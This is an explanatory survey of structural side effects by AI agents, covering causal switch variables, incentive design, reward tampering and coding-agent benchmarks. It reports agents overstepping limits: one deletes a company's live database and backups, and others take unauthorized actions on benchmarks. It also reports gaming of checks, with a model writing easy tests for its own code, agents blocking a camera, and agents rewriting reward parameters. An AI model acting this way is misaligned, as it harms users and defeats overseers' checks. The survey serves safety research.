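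The harder problem is deciding which variables are switches. A designer who names them has to anticipate every wire, valve, latch and password that the agent might disturb. *Discovering Agents* offers a partly automatic method. To test for an arrow between two variables, it changes the first, holds all the others fixed, and checks whether the second responds. The same test can be applied to variables that represent mechanisms, to map which mechanisms respond to which. But someone must still specify which variables exist and which of them represent mechanisms.

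The experiments also intervene on the things the penalty is supposed to protect. To learn that a wire is a switch, the agent would have to cut it, use a simulator, or have records of what happened when someone else cut it. An agent penalized for changing switches would have a reason not to run these experiments.

Even a complete list of switches would be too broad, because it would include the robot's own position. The penalty could be restricted to switches that keep their new values after the robot leaves. That would exempt crossing the room, but it would still penalize putting a plate back in a different cupboard, because the plate's position determines who can reach it.

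### Confining changes behind an interface

In *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym object to switch variables for a different reason. Adding these variables lets a model represent a change of mechanism, but makes it hard to tell which changes are permissible and what stays the same elsewhere. They instead treat a change of mechanism as a basic operation. They designed this approach for engineers who want to know whether a modification will guarantee a property in one part of a system without disturbing another.

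A system in this framework consists of components. Each component has a set of possible behaviours, a list of other components that serve as its inputs, and a mechanism that determines its next behaviour from its own current behaviour and those of its inputs. One component updates at each step. An intervention gives one or more components new mechanisms but leaves the lists of inputs unchanged.

An interface-cut divides the system into two sides that overlap only in a set of components called the interface. It must meet three conditions:

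- Components on the left read only components on the left or in the interface.
- Components on the right read only components on the right or in the interface.
- Components in the interface read only one another.

If an intervention changes mechanisms on one side and leaves the interface alone, everything already established about the other side remains true, because the conditions rule out any chain of influences from the changed side to the other. A companion paper, *Causality and Decision-making* (2025), illustrates this with a website whose front end and login service share only a logging component. Engineers change the front end's rule so that it serves stored copies of pages, and the login service stays as it was.

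Two rooms separated by a shut door fit this framework. Each room's temperature can depend on its own dial and on the weather, and the weather is the interface because it depends on nothing in either room. Cutting the first room's wire changes how its temperature depends on the dial and the weather. If an engineer has shown that the second room will never fall below 15 degrees, this remains true after the cut. A designer could therefore let a robot change anything in a storeroom but forbid it to change any mechanism outside.

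Suppose the robot wedges open the door between the rooms. The first room's temperature begins to depend on the second's, which wasn't on its list of inputs. The framework doesn't allow such an intervention, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the designer instead lists each temperature as a possible input to the other from the start, any cut that puts the rooms on different sides has to include both temperatures and the dials in the interface, because components in the interface take inputs only from one another. That leaves nothing to separate. The guarantee therefore depends on ruling out new connections across the boundary, which are the structural changes that most threaten loose coupling.

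The interface also limits ordinary communication. In the main application of *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, a retriever finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The documents reach the language model through a component called a port, which does not read from any other component. Only a designated intervention can write to the port, and that write changes the interface. The guarantee that a damaged retriever has no effect on the language model therefore lasts only until somebody passes along the next batch of documents.

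Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their account is qualitative and assumes fixed interfaces. It can establish that a change stays on one side but can't measure the size of the change, so it is closer to a rule than to an impact measure. They suggest adding probabilities and costs, so that an engineer could look for the lowest-cost change that guarantees a given property. The published work consists of proofs and a worked example, with no experiment on a learning agent.

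### If the agent describes the room differently

Replacing the dial's setting with D, the gap between the setting and the temperature, doubles the cut's arrow count from 2 to 4. The cut now removes the arrow from D to T and adds arrows from O to T, T to D and O to D. The total divergence stays at 1.25 as long as the tests are the same, because a one-to-one change of variables doesn't affect how distinguishable two distributions are. An interface between two rooms also remains an interface if each room's new variables all stay on that room's side.

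Adding a variable W for the wire is more damaging, because cutting the wire then changes no mechanism, and both the arrow count and the divergence fall to zero. An agent might begin with a tenant's model of the room, avoid the wire because of the penalty, and later learn enough about wiring to include W. It could then cut the wire without penalty. This would be a severe case of the drift Naiff and Goel warned about, in which a better model of the world makes a measure stop working.

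A designer could avoid this by fixing a short list of controls and outcomes and comparing how the outcomes respond from the two complete states:

d(s, b) = average over tests i of D(P(Y | s, do(i)) ‖ P(Y | b, do(i)))

Here Y is the next temperature, and each test i sets the dial to one of its 11 positions and the temperature to 20. The cut scores 1.25 whether or not the model includes W, because s contains the cut wire either way. If the tests set only the dial, the open freezer scores 3.125, more than the cut, because one room starts at 15 degrees and the other at 20. The designer decides what counts as state or structure by choosing what the tests hold equal. Someone would still have to choose the controls and outcomes for this measure, but would not have to list every wire behind them.

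### Repairs and renovations

Mending the wire changes the same two arrows as cutting it, resets the same switch and has the same divergence of 1.25. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 in reward by walking round the wire and gains 1 by mending a broken one. If it incurs the penalty once, any λ above 0.16 deters it from cutting the wire, and any λ above 0.8 also deters it from mending one. Values between 0.16 and 0.8 therefore prevent the cutting but allow the repair. If the repair earned only 0.1, any λ high enough to deter cutting would also deter mending.

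A comparison of structures needs some information about value, as do the comparisons of states that Lindner and colleagues examined. A list of approved changes can provide some of this information. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method for altering a robot's surroundings, the designer records each modification in a configuration file that the robot also uses. A structural penalty could use the recorded configuration as its baseline, so that approved changes would not be penalized. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly specify who may change which component. In their example, a safety owner may change only the guard that checks the language model's drafts. Making the guard block every unsafe draft is a welcome structural change, and one can show in their logic that no unsafe draft will pass as long as the guard rechecks whenever the draft might have changed.

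A penalty on structure, like one on state, can give an agent a reason to prevent any change to its surroundings. If the baseline is the structure at the start, a robot has a reason to lock out an electrician who comes to install a new thermostat. A penalty on switch variables would be especially restrictive with this baseline, because other people change switches whenever they open doors or move tools. A rule that only requires the robot to keep its own changes behind an interface gives it no reason to stop anyone else.

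With the inaction baseline, the robot has no reason to keep the electrician out if the visit would have happened anyway. But if its task is to mend a broken wire, it could collect the reward and then cut the wire again to match the baseline. The stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommend would penalize this cut separately. Detecting the cut doesn't require simulating the future, as comparing temperatures would, because the cut changes the mechanism immediately.

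Comparing mechanisms would also help in chaotic environments. A robot that crosses a room may change the date of next month's storm, but it doesn't change the equations that govern the weather, so it would get no penalty. Detecting delayed structural damage would still require looking ahead. If the robot spills acid that eats through the wire an hour later, the room still responds to the dial immediately after the spill as it did before.

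## Can an agent be left with no reason to alter a structure?

A penalty for cutting a wire leaves in place whatever the agent gains by cutting it, so the penalty has to be larger than that gain to deter the agent. Some researchers instead design the objective so that the agent gains nothing by altering a protected part of its surroundings.

Suppose a maintenance robot earns one point for each unit of energy it saves over the next ten steps. The thermostat room is at 20 degrees, and it is 10 degrees outside. The heater uses one unit of energy per step to replace the one degree the room would otherwise lose. The robot has time for only one job. It can switch off the lights in an empty corridor, which saves 0.3 units per step and 3 in total, or cut the thermostat's wire, which turns off the heater and saves 10. A one-off penalty would have to exceed 7 points to stop it from cutting the wire.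 Over 100 steps, the two jobs would earn 30 and 100 points, so the penalty would have to exceed 70.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also shows an agent's choices and rewards. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities the agent tries to maximize.
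- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are all the other variables.

An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. All other arrows show causal influence. The maintenance robot's decision influences the lights and the wire, both influence energy use, and energy use determines the reward.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. This is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this condition with a lecturer who wants good test results and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Attendance meets the condition because the decision affects it and it affects the results. Illness among the students also affects the results, but it doesn't meet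 the condition because the lecturer can't influence it. An earlier definition included everything an agent would like to control, so a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

The exact definition compares two expected rewards under an optimal policy:

E[U if X had the value it would have had under decision d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, X is the variable in question and d is some alternative decision. The agent has a control incentive on X if the two sides differ for every optimal policy. The maintenance robot's best choice is to cut the wire, which earns 10 points. If the wire alone were as it would have been had the robot done nothing, the heater would keep running and the robot would earn 0. The robot therefore has a control incentive on the wire.

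If no such path exists, there is no control incentive, whatever the equations are. A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. When it is 20 degrees outside, for example, the heater uses no energy, so the robot gains nothing by cutting the wire, even though the path is still there.

### Impact incentives

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends only on how fast it cleans the floor. Its quickest route runs over the wire, and its brushes wear through it. The robot has no control incentive on the wire, because it would finish just as quickly if the wire were unbreakable.

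Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive that covers side effects like this one. The definition compares a variable W under an optimal policy π with the same variable under a baseline policy π′:

E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c

Here δ is a distance and c is a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on W if the inequality holds for every optimal policy. If the baseline policy is to stand still, and δ is 1 whenever the wire's condition differs, the cleaning robot has an impact incentive for any c below 1. On the diagram, an impact incentive is possible whenever the decision influences both W and the reward, even if W doesn't influence the reward.

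This definition still misses some accidents because it requires every optimal policy to have the effect. If an equally quick route avoided the wire, the robot would have no impact incentive, but it might still take the route that damages the wire.

Carey also points out that an impact measure creates its own control incentive. A penalty for changes to the wire makes the reward depend on the wire, so the penalty can lead a robot to lock out an electrician.

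### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove a control incentive without adding a penalty. They call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. People's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which opinions a content recommender should encourage, but a recommender that is rewarded for each click could benefit from making its users more predictable.

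Their method has five steps:

1. The designer marks the delicate variables, Z.
2. The designer chooses a default action, such as doing nothing.
3. The designer estimates the values Z would have after the default action.
4. For each action the agent might take, the training program calculates the reward as though Z had those values, while everything else responds to the action as usual.
5. The agent learns to maximize this calculated reward.

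If the designer marks the maintenance robot's wire as delicate, the robot's options are worth the following:

| Action | Energy actually saved | Energy saved if the wire had stayed intact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off the lights | 3 | 3 |
| Cut the wire | 10 | 0 |

The robot now switches off the lights, no matter how many steps the savings last, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. The robot also has no reason to keep an electrician away from the wire or to mend the wire if it breaks, because the robot's effects on the wire's condition no longer change the calculated reward.

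The designer still has to mark the right variables. If only the wire is marked, the robot can save the same 10 units by smashing the heater. Marking the whole heating system would prevent this, but then the robot would get no credit for legitimate ways of saving on heating, such as shutting a window.

Delicate variables can also be difficult to estimate. The most principled method is to simulate what would happen to them under a trusted policy. Simpler methods use a rule for how the variables normally change, or keep them at their present values. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't measure the required quantity, because it combines the results of the agent's action with the state of a delicate variable, such as a wire, from a world in which the agent acted differently. A simulator can calculate this quantity, but only as accurately as it models the environment.

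### Experiments with delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and scored 10. Its score would have been −1 if the designer had remembered to include a penalty of 11 for pushing. An agent trained with the person's position marked as delicate took the long route and scored 1 with or without the penalty.

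The researchers then made this agent choose a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After a push, it took the short route, since the person was no longer in the way. With the penalty for pushing included, it scored 0.9 on average. The objective kept the agent from pushing the person in deliberately, but would not have rewarded it for helping the person out.

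The other experiment simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and the researchers marked the users' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the delicate variables reduced the drift in preferences. The recommendations remained about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when a recommender chose articles at random.

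The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. For example, a wire behind a locked cover is fairly stable, but one lying across the floor is not. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability.

### Tampering with the reward

An agent can also change the mechanism that turns outcomes into reward. This is a structural change if it lasts, and it has an obvious benefit for the agent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study it in a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area:

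reward = θ₁ × diamonds in goal area + θ₂ × rocks in goal area

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ₁ should be 1 and θ₂ should be −1. At the start, the program rewards rocks instead. The user corrects both numbers if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip either number by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary agent sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it earns 2 points, while the intended rule would give it 0.

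One remedy is for the agent to judge future states by its present reward function. At step k, it maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at a later step t and Θ stands for the two numbers. The agent then gains nothing directly from changing the function to give higher rewards. But if it takes into account that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions has no reason to protect or alter the function. It lets the user correct the numbers and collects diamonds.

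Another remedy is to have the agent learn the reward in a way that its actions can't bias. It might treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, unknown goal, or use the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a safe policy. Either way, the agent may still try to get more information by unacceptable means, such as forcing the user to answer questions.

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies. The reward can be based on the full history of actions and observations, or on the agent's own beliefs about the state of the world. The second remedy works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

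All these results depend on assumptions about which arrows are missing from the diagram. For example, the first remedy assumes the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

### Diagrams with mechanism nodes

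The models of reward tampering treat Θ as an ordinary variable that the agent can influence. *Discovering Agents* instead gives each mechanism variable its own node. In one example from the paper, a mouse on an icy grid chooses to go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter changes this to 10% and the mouse can learn about the change, it will start going left. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule.

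Such a diagram shows how an agent adapts to changed mechanisms, but it isn't designed to show a decision that changes a mechanism. Arrows can run between ordinary variables, between mechanisms, and from each mechanism to its own variable, but not from a decision to a mechanism. To test for a control incentive on the wire, a designer would still need to include the wire as an ordinary variable.

*Discovering Agents* also clarifies what it means for a system to have an incentive. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Similarly, a trained policy may be frozen, but the training process that produced it would have adapted to a different environment. An incentive can therefore belong to the training process rather than to the policy. Removing that incentive doesn't guarantee that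 the policy will behave well, because the policy might have learned to tamper in some other way.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the concept of control incentives to agents that plan over many steps. Their agent maximizes only its immediate reward, which includes a score for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer must base this score on whether the plan seems good, not on what happens afterwards. They prove that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary agent can have one on all of them.

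For the maintenance robot, cutting the wire saves 1 unit immediately and switching off the lights saves 0.3. Suppose the overseer adds 2.7 for the later savings from switching off the lights and nothing for those from cutting the wire. Switching off the lights is then worth 3 and cutting the wire is worth 1, so the robot leaves the wire alone. But an overseer who looked only at energy bills might add 9 for cutting the wire, and the robot would cut it.

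One of their experiments uses a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can collect points for both. The position of that box is a switch variable, because it determines whether filling the hole ends the episode. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, while agents trained with the new method pushed in one box as intended. The approval scores came from a policy that already did the task correctly, so this was an easy test of the overseer's foresight. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but at some planning horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

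In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With the new method, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of tests.

The method doesn't prevent tampering that increases the agent's reward within a single step. It may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues considered it unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

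### When cutting the wire is an accident

Whether incentive design protects the wire depends on why the robot cuts it.

| Why the robot cuts the wire | Control incentive | Impact incentive | Does a path-specific objective help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop the heater from using energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To clear its way to the freezer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its quickest cleaning route wears the wire through | No | Yes | No |
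| It happens to choose that route over an equally quick one | No | No | No |

The designer can calculate the journey time of the robot going to the freezer as though the wire still blocked the path. Calculating the cleaning robot's reward as though the wire were intact changes nothing, because that reward never depended on the wire. Only a penalty or a constraint, such as a rule against driving over wires, gives the cleaning robot a reason to avoid the wire. If another route is equally quick, any penalty above zero is enough.

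Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is deliberate manipulation, and impact measures when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent any deviation. By this rule, designers would usually choose a path-specific objective for users' opinions and an impact measure for heating wires.

The diagnosis also depends on how the designer draws the diagram. Carey describes an agent that estimates the total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the designer models the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the diagram shows a control incentive on the future state. If the designer models only the part that picks the highest estimate, changes to the future state look like only a side effect. The machine behaves the same way in both cases, so a designer who relied on the second diagram could overlook a danger.

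The two approaches can also work together. Suppose the maintenance robot would sever the wire by driving over it on the shortest route to the light switch, and a detour would reduce its reward by 0.2 points. With the ordinary reward, driving over the wire earns 13 points (3 from the lights and 10 from the heater) and the detour earns 2.8, so a penalty would have to exceed 10.2 to prevent the damage. With a path-specific objective, driving over the wire earns only 3, so any penalty above 0.2 is enough, provided that it applies to the actual wire and not the imagined intact one.

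## How could an agent or its overseers notice a structural change?

A designer can penalize a robot for cutting a wire only if someone or something detects the cut. Watching the temperature may not reveal the cut, because on a mild day the temperature may not change.

Real rooms fluctuate, though, so an observer who watches for long enough could tell that something had changed without touching anything. Suppose the dial and the weather are both at 20 degrees, and each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. With the wire intact, the heater removes half of any deviation at the next step, so the temperature typically strays about 1.2 degrees from 20. After the cut, only a tenth of each deviation disappears per step, and the typical deviation grows to about 2.3 degrees.

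The observer still couldn't tell what had changed. If the heater had lost four-fifths of its strength instead, the 0.5 in the room's equation would have fallen to 0.1. With the dial at 20, the room with the weak heater follows next T = T + 0.1(20 − T), and so does the room with the cut wire when it is 20 degrees outside. The two faults need different repairs, but the rooms behave identically until somebody turns the dial or the outside temperature changes.

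### Tests have side effects too

Suppose an inspector turns the dial from 20 to 25 degrees for one step. The next temperature should be about 22.5 if the wire is intact and about 20 if it isn't, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations. Turning the dial only to 21 would disturb the room less, but the difference would shrink to 0.5 degrees, so the inspector would need about 25 separate tests, each starting from 20 degrees, to be equally sure.

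The stronger test also leaves the room too warm for a few steps. A penalty that added up the temperature differences would be 5 for this test, half the penalty for leaving the freezer open, so it would give the robot a reason not to check its own work. To establish that the robot caused the fault, somebody must also have tested the dial before the robot arrived.

A mechanism can pass a test even after losing its margin of safety. The smoke alarm with three sensors, for example, still sounds after somebody disconnects one, as long as smoke reaches the other two. An inspector can find the fault in two tests by exposing only two sensors to smoke each time and using a different pair in the second test. Testing other mechanisms in place would do too much damage. A full test of a sprinkler, for example, soaks the room.

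### An agent whose model leaves out the wire

People can't plan a test of a mechanism they haven't thought of. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) attribute many side effects to models that cover only part of what an agent's actions affect. One of their examples is a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules but splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles.

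An agent's model may lack some side effects because designers find them hard to foresee, because the agent may work in a different setting from the one it trained in, and because people differ in which effects they mind. For instance, the risk that a robot vacuum cleaner would catch the hair of someone lying on the floor emerged only after people in Asia began using it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing an effect from recognizing it as undesirable. A robot may see the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. In the wire example, the robot can fail to do either. A robot with only a thermometer observes no effect on a mild day, and one with a camera may see two loose ends without realizing that they have anything to do with the heating.

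Feedback from people can partly make up for this. If somebody complains whenever the robot drives through a certain doorway, it can learn to avoid the doorway even though its model contains no wire. But complaints about structural changes tend to come late. If there is a 10% chance each day that somebody turns the dial, it will take ten days on average before anyone discovers that the wire is cut. A robot that takes 100 actions a day will have taken about 1,000 by then, and the person complaining won't know which one caused the damage. The robot would find out sooner if the damage interfered with its own task, such as if the wire also powered the freezer.

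Planning software has a related problem. A planner searches a model for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The model lists facts that can change, called fluents, and the effect of each action on them. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that people have often written the model and the goal together, which forced them to think about the relevant part of the world. If the planner learns its model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains. For the thermostat room, this could go wrong in several ways:

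- The model has no fluent for the wire, so nobody can directly instruct the planner to keep the wire intact.
- The model has the fluent, but wrongly predicts that driving over the wire is harmless. The planner then cuts the wire even if the goal forbids it.
- The model is accurate, but the person setting the goal doesn't know that it includes the wire and leaves the wire out of the goal.

In the last case, the planner has enough information to notice the side effect by itself. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oily squares, so the oil is a switch variable for their movements. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model includes the oil, so the planner can count how many of the animals' possible goals the oil would block, and it cleans a few squares. The researchers wrote this model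 by hand, so the example shows what a planner can do with the right fluents, but learned models may not contain them.

They also suggest monitoring for side effects while a plan is under way. Existing systems check whether the goal is still achievable. A robot could also compare each temperature reading with its model's prediction. In freezing weather, this comparison would reveal the cut within one step, but on a mild day it would show no discrepancy.

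### How much must a capable agent know?

A sufficiently capable agent might understand the heating system without anyone listing its parts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to support this hope with a theorem about agents that make good decisions under a wide range of changes to their environment.

A betting game shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a room will be warm and earns 1 point if it is right. An experimenter announces that somebody will set the dial to 25 with probability q, and will otherwise cool the room directly, which guarantees that it won't be warm. Let p be the probability that the room is warm when the dial is set to 25. The agent should bet on "warm" only if q × p is above 0.5. If it starts doing so when q passes 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, so the experimenter has learned how the dial affects the room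 just by watching the agent's bets.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, enough such experiments reveal every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the agent's reward. An agent that always chooses optimally must therefore have the same information as a causal model of those variables. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the experimenter recovers an approximate model that may leave out weak arrows. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract a causal model from a robust agent to understand the system it controls. Overseers might use the same method to learn which mechanisms an agent's causal model includes.

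However, the theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's reward, and side effects often change other things. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes to a freezer can do so perfectly without knowing how the heating works. A maintenance robot rewarded for saving energy would need to know about the wire, but it would then also know what it could gain by cutting it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, as when the experimenter announces the odds. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because coping with unannounced changes requires at least as much knowledge. But an agent could know what to do after somebody cuts the wire and still fail to notice that it has been cut.

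Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is true of a bet on the temperature but not of a robot driving across a room. They expected that the result could be extended, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

### People who still trust the dial

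On a mild day, the tenants still believe the dial works after the robot has cut the wire. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on work with Toryn Klassen and Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, McIlraith (2023) describes side effects that are changes in what others know or believe. If someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, the person who was looking forward to it falsely believes it is still there. If someone changes a password, the account's owner no longer knows how to log in.

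Both state changes and structural changes can leave people with outdated beliefs, as the cake and password examples show. Eating the cake changes the state of the fridge, while the password is a switch variable that determines whether typing the old characters opens the account. But state changes are often easier to notice. Anyone who enters a room with an open freezer can feel the cold, whereas a cut wire may give people no reason to revise their beliefs.

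These beliefs can cause further harm. Suppose a tenant goes away for a cold weekend, trusting the thermostat to protect some houseplants that die below 10 degrees. If it is 0 degrees outside and the room starts at 20, the room falls below 10 at the seventh step. If the robot had reported the cut wire, the tenant could have moved the plants and prevented this loss, even without a repair.

McIlraith argues that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. True information can also cause harm when it combines with a false belief. Someone who hears that a shopping mall is open, but doesn't know there is a pandemic, may go there and fall ill.

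Her remedy extends the approach in *Be Considerate*, in which an agent considers how its actions will affect other people's future well-being and abilities. In the houseplant example, the agent would have to predict what the tenant will do while wrongly believing that the heating works. If the agent assumed the tenant knew about the cut, it would fail to predict the loss.

### Comparing a computer before and after a task

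Many switch variables are easier to inspect in software. A file's permissions determine who can read or change it. A configuration file might determine which database a program uses, and a list of dependencies determines which outside code the program runs. Because a computer stores all of these explicitly, an overseer can record them before and after an agent works and list the differences.

Suppose a smart thermostat stores the line "heating: enabled" in a file and an agent changes it to "disabled". An overseer who compares the file with an earlier copy would see the change at once, even on a mild day when the heating would be off anyway, and wouldn't have to turn the dial to test it. Comparing files doesn't show what a changed line does, but the overseer can find out by running the altered program on a copy of the system, without disturbing anyone. The comparison also covers only what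 the overseer recorded, so it could miss an email the agent sent or a change it made on another company's server.

Several benchmarks from 2026 automate comparisons of this kind. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a harmless task and then runs two hidden tests, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent has to add the contents of one file to another with a script that is safe to run more than once. One solution empties the first file so that a second run has nothing to add. The combined file is correct, but the agent has destroyed a file that the user never asked it to change.

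*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. It keeps the environment and the correct action the same but varies how clearly the user states the action, the target and how much is at stake. A program then checks differences between files, commands, and effects on simulated services. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) places agents in whole software projects and judges their actions and the changes they leave behind. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) counts actions that go beyond what a harmless request authorized.

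| Benchmark | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 150 | Agents completed 95.1% on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and also caused the harm |
| Ji and colleagues | 69, each worded in 32 ways | 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, depending on the agent |
| Hu and colleagues | 716 | Even the best of 13 models had a harmful violation rate above 54% |
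| Qu and colleagues | 500 | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs went beyond the request, depending on the model and the product running it |

These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues searched for small wording changes that led weaker models to cause harm, and kept the best 150 of 1,046 cases. Some of Hu and colleagues' tasks contain malicious instructions hidden in project files, which is a different problem from side effects. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues give their figure as a share of all runs, but in their introduction they count only runs in which the agent acted.

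When Qu and colleagues removed the explicit statement of what the coding agent Claude Code was allowed to do, its rate of unauthorized actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. A benchmark that lists the limits in its instructions may therefore make agents look better at inferring unstated limits than they are.

### Do the benchmarks separate data from configuration?

None of these headline rates separates altered data from altered mechanisms. Chen and colleagues label their tasks by type of harm, and the labels can overlap. About 51% of the tasks involve deleting or emptying files, 23% involve loosened permissions, and 15% involve changes to configuration, services or system settings. A separate success rate for the last two groups would come closest to measuring structural side effects.

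Ji and colleagues divide their tasks into nine areas, including project dependencies, deployment and infrastructure. They found that overly broad actions were concentrated in the areas that control running systems. Changes in these areas include silencing an alert, after which nothing seems wrong until a fault occurs that the alert should have reported. However, they sort tasks by what the user wanted changed, which may differ from what the agent damaged. Hu and colleagues sort their tasks by the cause of the unsafe behaviour, such as a risky choice by the agent or a warning it overlooked.

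*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists unintended behaviours by agents that operate computers, with separate entries for changes to network, application and account settings, alongside actions such as submitting a form or making a purchase. A benchmark that scored these entries separately could compare how often agents change settings with how often they change data.

The evidence a benchmark uses also determines what it can detect. Chen and colleagues check only the final state, and acknowledge that this would miss an agent that gave everyone access to a file and later restored the original permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* examines every successful change an agent makes, so it would count both permission changes if neither was authorized. But its office tasks mostly involve changes to data.

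It also tested a policy of asking for confirmation. For three models, the policy reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Qu and colleagues similarly found fewer unauthorized actions with OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing, than with three more permissive products. But confirmation works only if people read the requests. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, that users approve 93% of the tool's permission requests. Many of those requests may have been harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything may also approve a harmful change to a setting.

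### Reported incidents

Reports of actual damage include both kinds of change. Qu and colleagues mention an agent on the coding platform Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025. Deleting records is a state change, because the database still stores and retrieves records by the same rules, but it is serious if nobody has another copy.

In a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, an agent working on a task for a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. Ji and colleagues report that this disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system. Deleting the live data was a state change. Deleting the backups was also a structural change, because they acted as a switch variable that determined whether the company could restore the database after a loss. Had the agent deleted only the backups, the software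 would have kept working, and the company might not have noticed until it next needed them. Trying to restore a backup to a spare machine would have revealed the problem sooner.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 reported incidents and exploits, includes a clearer example of a structural change. While installing a tool server, which gives an agent access to additional tools, an agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it. The user lost the settings and access tokens for every server. According to the study, neither users nor agents can reliably recognize what an agent's actions do to files. This is a reason to have a separate program compare the system before and after the agent acts.

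Some structural changes cause small, regular losses. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that set up an expensive, enterprise-level database for only 35 megabytes of data, wasting $2,400 over six months. Like the cooling unit left running in the thermostat room, the database kept adding to the waste, at about $400 a month. Comparing the settings would have revealed the choice on the first day, but only someone who knew the prices and the size of the data would have recognized it as a mistake.
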